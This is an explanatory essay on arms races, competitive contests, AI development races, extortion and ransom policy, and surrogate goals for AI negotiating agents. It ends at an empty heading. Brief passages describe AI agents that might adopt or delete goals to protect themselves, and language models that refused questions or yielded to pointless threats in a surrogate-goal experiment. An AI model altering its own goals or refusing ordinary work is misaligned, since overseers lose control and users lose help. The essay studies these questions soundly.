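The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down a simple model of an arms race between the world wars. Let x and y be the two sides' stocks of arms. They change at the rates

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + h.

Here a measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock, and m measures how strongly the cost of its own stock holds it back. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances and ambitions that make a side want arms even if its rival has none.

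Let a = 0.5 and m = 1. Each side then settles at half the other's stock plus its own grievance. Suppose the first side's grievance, g, rises by 1, perhaps because a more ambitious government takes office. The first side adds 1 unit of arms, the rival responds with 0.5, the first side responds to that with 0.25, and so on. Once the additions become negligible, the first side has 1.33 more units than before and the rival has 0.67 more. The first side's lead has grown by 0.67 and the combined stock by 2.

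| Strength of reaction, a (with m = 1) | Rise in own arms | Rise in rival's arms | Rise in lead | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 1.2 | no limit | no limit | 0.45 | no limit |

The race settles only if a is less than m. If the two sides have different values of a and m, the product of their reactions must be less than the product of their restraints. In the last row each side reacts too strongly for this, so both stocks grow until something outside the model, such as bankruptcy or war, stops them. The lead still settles at 0.45, so a government that watched only its lead would not notice the growth.

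Whether the push succeeds depends on what the first side wanted. If it wanted an advantage, the push still works, but the rival's reaction reduces the gain in its lead from 1 to 0.67. If it wanted safety, the push can leave it worse off. Suppose the first side needs w units of its own arms to offset each unit of the rival's, so that its safety is x − wy. With a = 0.5, the push changes safety by 1.33 − 0.67w. If w is 1, safety rises by 0.67. If w is 3, as it might be when attack has a large advantage, safety falls by 0.67, although it would have risen by 1 if the rival had not reacted. In general, the push lowers safety when w is greater than m/a.

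Richardson said his equations showed what people would do if they did not stop to think. They do not cover a government that foresees its rival's response and either holds back or builds faster in the hope that the rival will give up.

### The naval race between Britain and Germany

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, didn't expect to outbuild Britain, but he wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would risk its naval supremacy by fighting it. He thought this would make Britain more accommodating.

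Britain built more ships instead, and brought many existing ones home to the North Sea. It also settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. In 1909, after reports that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, the British government agreed to build eight new dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, two more than the Admiralty had originally requested. Germany began to put its army first again around 1912. When war came in 1914, Britain had roughly 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

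A reaction as strong as Britain's can make even a push for advantage fail. Suppose Britain's reaction is 1.5, while m stays at 1 and Germany's reaction at 0.5. If Germany's ambition rises by 1, its fleet grows by 4 units and Britain's by 6, so Germany falls 2 units further behind. The race still settles down, because the product of the two reactions, 0.75, is less than 1.

Tirpitz's plan probably backfired, since Germany got a more hostile Britain and no useful leverage over it. The fleet was only part of the reason, because Britain had its own motives for ending expensive disputes with France and Russia and might have done so even if Germany had built fewer ships.

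Historians and political scientists disagree more about whether this was a security dilemma, which requires that both sides mainly wanted safety. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain but the British overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German colonies and trade. He says Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of his four situations, yet he puts much of the blame for the hostility between the two countries on Germany's "ill-chosen policy". If Germany wanted to change the status quo, better information about its intentions would have alarmed Britain further.

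Jervis's conditions also fit the armies better than the navies. Generals on both sides believed that whoever moved first would win. At sea, submarines, mines and coastal guns protected each fleet in port, and both navies began the war on the defensive. But it was hard to classify a battleship as a weapon of attack or defence, so the naval race resembles the milder dilemma in the top right of the table. Montgomery uses the race as one of three cases to illustrate how hard it is to reassure a rival.

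Jervis adds that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. But Richardson's best-known test compared the combined military budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The test uses only a handful of observations, all from years when every budget was rising, and it leaves out Britain.

### Contests that use up the prize

Rivals can also waste their efforts when neither threatens the other. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which each competitor's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back.

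Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A firm that raised its spending to 30 would win 54.5 per cent of the time, but its expected net gain would fall to 24.5. If it cut its spending to 20, its expected net gain would be 24.4. If both firms spent 1, they would have the same chance of winning and save 48 between them.

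With n identical competitors, each spends 100(n − 1)/n².

| Competitors | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When a new competitor joins, each of the others spends slightly less, but total spending rises. Ten competitors together spend nine-tenths of the prize's value.

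Rivals in this contest don't always match an increase. If one of two firms doubles its spending from 25 to 50, the other does best by cutting back to about 21. The first firm then wins 71 per cent of the time, but its net gain falls from 25 to about 21. A manager with a target for market share would call this a success, even though the owner loses money by it. The model also treats all the spending as waste, which is roughly right for lobbying over a licence, but competing laboratories may make useful discoveries along the way.

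### A race to build AI

Competitors racing to build a dangerous technology may sacrifice safety as well as spend money to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

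The teams also share the same enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing to a rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0.5, it is halfway between a disaster and winning. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so when μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

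| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. So does more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Extra teams lower the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

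The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that each team chooses its precautions once. Real companies release a series of AI models and can change course when they see what their rivals do.

### Founding a rival to make AI safer

OpenAI is the best-documented case of people entering this race because they feared who would win it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk was worried about Google's laboratory DeepMind, and wrote in a 2016 email that its progress was causing him "extreme mental stress" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*).

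OpenAI's founders thought about safety. Emails that OpenAI later published show that in November 2015 Altman planned to require the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group", according to the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*.

Musk now says the effort accelerated the race he had hoped to slow. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he also blames the later split that produced Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. He is not a neutral witness, since he has sued OpenAI and started a competitor, xAI. But Google visibly reacted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, rushing out its own chatbot and merging its two main AI laboratories.

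Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and other companies could have built on it. The founders succeeded if their goal was to stop Google from dominating AI, but they may well have made things worse if they wanted AI to be developed more slowly and carefully.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories are racing and whichever wins has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A third, safety-minded laboratory enters, and the extra competition raises that figure to 36 per cent for the original two. If the entrant wins a third of the time, it lowers the overall risk only if its own risk is below 18 per cent, half that of its rivals, so being a little more careful than they are isn't enough. But if its example also brings its rivals' risk back down to 30 per cent, it lowers the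 overall risk as long as its own is below 30 per cent.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on that second effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

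The case against staying out is that others will build the technology anyway. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this. With an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk falls from 80 to 75 per cent when one of five teams drops out, but from 50 per cent to zero when one of two does. Abstaining therefore reduces the risk least when many teams are competing, and the risk could rise if the team that leaves was the most careful.

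This argument assumes that the others' effort doesn't depend on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, whereas supporters of racing treat it as the best choice whatever the opponent does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Which side is right depends largely on how much of each country's effort is a response to the other's, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

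### Slowing down alone

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His November essay proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

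These measures gain less time than one would expect from their length. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
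| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The direct effect is already tiny, so the figure is not evidence that rivals have made up for the delay. The figure also measures only lost speed, and the delay could be worth more if Anthropic uses it to improve security.

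*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

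A larger sacrifice by one company might achieve more, but still much less than a rule for all companies. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. At the pace that would be best for them jointly, this takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. If one laboratory adopts that pace, the others cut the share of computing power they put into making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

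The restrained laboratory therefore gets about 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule, which counts against the claim that rivals fully offset its restraint. But this result depends on a large prize for winning. Gan finds that when the prize is smaller, rivals can respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

Gan also calculates why the laboratories go so fast. Under a common rule, they would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to compensate for later profits. A racing laboratory would require a cut of about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 because a month's delay lowers its odds of winning the prize. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project,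 and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent.

### Agreements and how to check them

The two firms in Tullock's contest could agree to spend 12.50 each. They would keep their even chances and each net 37.50 instead of 25. But a firm that secretly raised its spending to about 23 would net 41.80. If the contest repeats with no known end, the cheating firm nets 4.30 a round more than under the agreement until the other firm notices, and 12.50 a round less after the agreement collapses. Cheating is therefore less profitable the sooner the other firm notices.

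AI companies face a similar problem. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked DeepMind's Demis Hassabis if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and he said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each permanently stop developing a technology. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. When trust is low, meaning each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. When trust is moderate, faster detection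 can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and restart. Firms race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. A firm that can hide its latest models builds a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, concluding that fear of coming second makes rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. The papers differ on whether a rival can still respond usefully after the other side moves. If the first to arrive gains a decisive lead, ending an agreement in response comes too late, so the threat of doing so deters no one.

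This also helps explain why information is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* and mostly helpful here. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a team to cut corners, whereas seeing that a rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. Inspectors would do best to report what a company is doing, such as how much computing power it uses to train models, without revealing how good its unreleased models are, though these two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice.

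An agreement also has to limit what the parties compete on. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like. Gan tested a version of this arrangement by raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories responded by developing AI faster, and the risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share devoted to safety and a common limit on speed, the risk fell to about 4 per cent.

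Given Jervis's second condition, states could ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Such treaties are rare, partly because many weapons are also useful for defence. But states can sometimes build more weapons without threatening a rival's ability to strike back. Jervis argued in 1978 that missiles on submarines allowed this, because they could retaliate against an enemy's cities but couldn't find and destroy its submarines. Safety research is perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI, although a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to the company that owns it.

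States can accept an agreement more easily if they would survive being cheated. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States can't gain enough time alone. He wants it to pause AI research and negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want to risk an authoritarian state getting there first.

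## When a known value becomes a target for threats

Rivals in a race want the same prize or fear what the winner will do with it, whereas a kidnapper takes a child only because the parents will pay to get the child back.

His decision depends on three quantities. Let d be the value of what he demands, c the cost to him of carrying out the threat, and p the chance that the target yields. If he carries out the threat whenever the target refuses, threatening pays when

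pd > (1 − p)c.

With d = 10 and c = 2, the threatener gains on average when p is above one sixth. He loses 0.8 on average at p = 0.1 and gains 1.6 at p = 0.3.

The harm to the target does not appear in this formula, but it affects p. Tobias Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a target that loses R if it yields, and T if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. If the target thinks theTHREATENER will do so with probability P, it does better to yield when R is less than P × T. For example, if R is 10 and P is one in five, the target yields when T is more than 50.

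The threatener has to guess how much the target cares. If he thinks T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60, he puts p at one sixth and has nothing to gain from a threat. Suppose the target then runs a public campaign about how much the thing matters, and the threatener widens his range to between 0 and 100. He now puts p at one half and expects to gain 4, so the campaign has made the thing worth threatening, even if it also raised money to protect it.

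According to the Council on Foreign Relations, kidnappers in the Sahel and Nigeria may themselves publicise their foreign victims widely, which pressures European governments to pay.

### What makes extortion work

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a target that knows this can ignore him. In Baumann's model, a threat becomes believable only if the threatener might benefit from carrying it out, perhaps by gaining a reputation for ruthlessness. The target can't tell whether he would benefit, so it may refuse a threatener who will carry out the threat.

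*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a post on Baumann's website, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it.

The post gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The threatener must have much to gain compared with what she could lose, here $1,000 against $500. The target must save little by refusing if the threat is not carried out, compared with the extra loss if it is, here $1,000 against $9,000. Carrying out the threat must also hurt the target far more than the threatener, here by 20 to 1.

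That last ratio largely determines whether any demand can work, because Alice can choose her demand but not the damage. If the button destroyed only $1,000 of Bob's money, she might have to cut her demand to $200 to tempt him to pay, and $200 would hardly justify risking $500.

Bob can also make the threat more expensive for Alice to carry out. If he is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of her money, pressing the button costs her $2,500 in total. Her threat would then be profitable on average only if the chance of Bob yielding were above 71 per cent, up from 33 per cent.

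Giving in can cost Bob much more than $1,000 if other people hear about it and make demands of their own. In the 1790s, for example, the US Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews from Algiers, according to War on the Rocks. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded a payment too, and over the next 20 years pirates captured another 700 Americans.

### Commitment and the refusal to pay

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how someone can make a threat believable even if he would rather not carry it out. He can give up the choice, for instance by staking his reputation on going ahead or by leaving the matter to someone who will follow orders. Schelling argued more generally that people can strengthen their bargaining position by binding themselves, because this leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster.

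A target can bind itself too. If the police freeze a family's bank accounts as soon as a relative disappears, the family can't pay, and a kidnapper who knows this has less reason to take anyone. But this works only if the kidnapper learns of the commitment before he makes his own. If both sides bind themselves, he carries out the threat and both lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, worries about a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

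A public promise never to pay is weaker than a frozen account because the target can still yield, though doing so would be embarrassing. The promise's value therefore depends on whether threateners believe it. Suppose a threatener thinks a bluffing target would yield half the time. With d = 10 and c = 2, the promise deters him only if he is at least two-thirds sure that it is sincere. If he is only half sure, he puts p at a quarter and makes the threat. A sincere target then refuses and suffers the harm, so it can end up worse off than if it had no policy.

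Presidents since Nixon have said that the United States makes no concessions to hostage-takers, yet in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing Americans held in Lebanon. Kidnappers there released some hostages and took others. The political scientist Dani Gilbert called the no-concessions policy "one of the great myths of U.S. foreign policy" in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

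Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, adds that some kidnappers may never have heard of the policy and others may not care about it. They may be seeking rewards that a U.S. refusal doesn't remove, such as payment from the victim's family or employer, publicity, a shield against air strikes, or a concession from another government.

### What the ransom evidence supports

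*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best-known statistical case for refusing concessions. The researchers studied terrorist kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 and grouped the victims' countries by how often kidnappers had won concessions; Jenkins gives the rates.

| Victims' countries | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
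|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries with a reputation for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues then modelled the number of kidnappings, allowing the underlying rate to jump at dates inferred from the data. They estimated that kidnappers' past successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period. Sandler described conceding as "essentially trading one for one" (quoted in Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had also found that past concessions generated more later kidnappings than any other factor in the model.

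According to Jenkins, the 87 per cent is an increase that Britain and the United States avoided by refusing, so it depends on the model's estimate of what would otherwise have happened. It doesn't mean that kidnappers took 87 per cent more French people than Americans. The United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, and Sandler expected it to stay the main target whatever it did.

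New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), however, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 from the United States, 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain. These counts don't adjust for how many people from each country were working in dangerous places, so refusing to pay may still have kept the American figure lower than it would otherwise have been.

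A 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins summarises, suggests that jihadist groups mostly take whoever is within reach, so refusing to pay ransoms might not protect a country's own citizens. Nationality matters more after capture. These groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. New America similarly found that 81 per cent of jihadists' hostages from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of that gap, but refusing to pay must make it harder to get people back.

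A hostage researcher writing for Good Authority says that several think-tank reports find that refusal doesn't deter kidnapping, while a small academic literature finds that concessions encourage it. Both could be right if kidnappers can't tell which travellers come from countries that pay. Suppose half of all travellers come from countries that never pay and half from countries that pay 40 per cent of the time. Then p is 20 per cent for everyone, and with d = 10 and c = 2 kidnapping is still profitable. If the second group paid only 30 per cent of the time, p would be 15 per cent and kidnapping would not be profitable. A country that refuses alone may therefore lose its hostages while sharing any deterrent benefit with countries that pay.

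The relationship may change direction. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,435 events in 125 countries and found that a higher rate of successful negotiation was followed by more terrorism up to a rate of about 20 per cent, and by less terrorism above that. Most of the rates in the table are not far from 20 per cent, so if the two studies measure comparable things, it is hard to predict the effect of a slightly softer or harder policy.

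Evidence from particular countries most strongly supports the claims that large payments attract more demands and that a refusal can move the threat to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead of officials. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does. The threat calculation suggests one reason. Suppose the risk of arrest lowers the expected payoff of every kidnapping by 4, whether or not anybody pays. With the earlier figures, p would then have to exceed one half, instead of one sixth, for kidnapping to be worthwhile, and the government wouldn't have to convince anyone that it would let a hostage die.

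### Generosity that needs no threat

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). A generous person prefers to help, whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this, so he has less reason to help himself, although he threatens nobody and may be fond of the giver.

Suppose a man can earn 10 by working, and the effort bothers him as much as losing 6 would. His sister promises to top up his income if it falls below some minimum. If the minimum is 3, he works and earns 10, and she pays nothing. If it is 5, he stops working, because working is worth only 4 to him once he counts the effort. His income halves and she pays all of it. She would have to guarantee more than 10 to raise his income above what he earned under the lower minimum.

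Whether the more generous promise backfired depends on her goal. If she wanted him to have more money or to support himself, it did. If she only wanted him to be content with his life, it worked, since he prefers the result.

The giver could say that she will help only if the recipient works. But if he stops working anyway, she would rather feed him than watch him go hungry, and he knows it. Buchanan suggested that the giver hand the decision to an agent instructed to follow rules she had chosen in advance. This is strategic delegation again, and it works only if the recipient believes that the agent won't relent.

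### Giving threats something harmless to aim at

Most defences against extortion are meant to lower p or raise c. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target something its owner doesn't care about. It changes what happens when a threat fails, without changing p or c. The theorem on beneficial distortions showed that an actor can gain by wanting something slightly different from its true interest, and here the difference is a new goal.

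*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent negotiate for him. Alice wants him out of the local market and could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Before she makes the threat, Bob makes his agent care as much about stopping her from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements, and lets her confirm that it does.

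Alice can now threaten to burn the money. This would cost her the same as the advertisements, and the agent is just as likely to yield. Sometimes it does yield, and Bob has to leave the market. But if it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has burnt $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

To see how much this could be worth, suppose that Bob would lose 10 and Alice would gain 10 if he left the market. The advertisements would cost him 50, and carrying out either threat would cost her 2. The agent yields 30 per cent of the time unless Bob tells it never to yield.

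| Bob's approach | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yield 30% of the time, no surrogate goal | 38 | 1.6 |
| Never yield, but Alice doesn't believe it | 50 | −2 |
| Never yield, and Alice believes it | 0 | 0 |
| Yield 30% of the time, with a surrogate goal | 3 | 1.6 |

Bob would do best if Alice believed he would refuse to give in to her threat. The surrogate goal is nearly as good for him, and Alice has no reason to resist it because she expects to gain as much as before.

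### What a surrogate goal has to get right

Baumann says in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that such a goal mustn't interfere with the agent's other aims. An agent that hated all burning of money might waste Bob's resources on campaigning against an art project that burns banknotes. Baumann's own example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, an issue that hardly ever comes up. Alternatively, the goal could stay dormant until somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is difficult.

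The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one. If someone who fears death adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both goals. Even when the goals are unrelated, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten both at once. Baumann proposes making the agent dislike larger spheres more, so that the threatener can escalate without threatening anything that matters.

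Threateners must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If they don't, they will keep threatening what they threatened before, and the goal will give no protection. An agent that has already adopted the goal has a reason to hide it, because announcing it invites threats against the spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start, and might one day be able to show others exactly what its goals are.

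Finally, the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will face more of them and give away more. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it by targeting the original goal. The balance is hard to keep because conditions change, as when a new mining technique makes platinum spheres cheap. Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in step with the original. Burning $100, for example, becomes easier or harder to threaten in step with spending $100 on advertisements.

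### Private information and goals that won't stay put

These requirements can conflict. People usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent that never devotes resources to its surrogate goal gives observers little reason to believe the goal is real, but devoting resources to it is wasteful. The conflict would disappear if others could inspect goals directly, but until they can, the owner may have to accept some waste.

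A threatener may also know things that the target doesn't. Alice might have a cousin who will place the advertisements for free, and then she would still prefer to threaten Bob's business. Bob can allow for this by making the surrogate threat cheaper or more rewarding to carry out, but doing so strengthens her bargaining position.

Baumann's 2019 model quantifies this. The threatener's private gain or loss from carrying out each threat follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner chooses how much more attractive to make the surrogate on average. The table applies his formulas to a threat that would cause the owner a loss of 50 and that the threatener would carry out one time in ten, using the largest bargaining loss the model allows.

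| Extra attraction of the surrogate | Chance that the threat falls on it | Expected harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

With these figures, it is worth deflecting most threats but not nearly all of them. The surrogate goal is much less useful when the threatened harm is small, so it suits threats of very bad outcomes better than everyday haggling.

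Baumann reports a deeper objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that truly cares about platinum spheres has the same reason for protecting them as it once had for protecting its life. This makes the arrangement unstable, because the agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to shield the first, or delete the first so that nobody can threaten it.

Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, though he admits that simply making goals impossible to change might be a mistake, since there could be good reasons to change them that nobody has thought of yet. He also replies that an agent following updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy for every situation and sticking to it, could take threats against the spheres seriously because that is the best policy. It would never need to care about spheres, so it would have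 no new goal to delete. This answers the objection for that kind of agent, but nobody knows whether real AI systems will reason this way.

### A trial with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with several versions. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money instead. They also included pointless threats that the models were supposed to ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

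The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means training the model further, here on examples of the desired responses. The third asked a model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation. The fourth was the same, but with fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

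The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to yield if the conversation shows that the threat is a surrogate and no real harm will follow. If the rewriting is accurate, the fresh conversation contains no sign that the threat was harmless.

For each scenario, the team took 20 responses and compared how often the model yielded to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model yielded to the ordinary threat. They also ran 1,216 scenarios in which somebody might burn money but nobody was making a threat, where the model's behaviour was supposed to stay the same.

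| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | More than 10% |

The team prefers the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions, though GPT-4's scores did not drop much. However, GPT-3.5 refused so many of the three-step method's rewriting tasks that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

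These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. The lack of a real threatener is a bigger limitation. The experiment showed that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one. The models could also do nothing except yield or refuse. A real business could answer hostile advertisements with its own, but it isn't obvious what the matching response to burning money would be.

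The researchers also had to revise their instructions to get sensible behaviour. In early trials, some models never yielded at all, and even strong ones often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final instructions corrected both problems, so the results are weak evidence of how an unprepared model would handle extortion.

### Safe Pareto improvements

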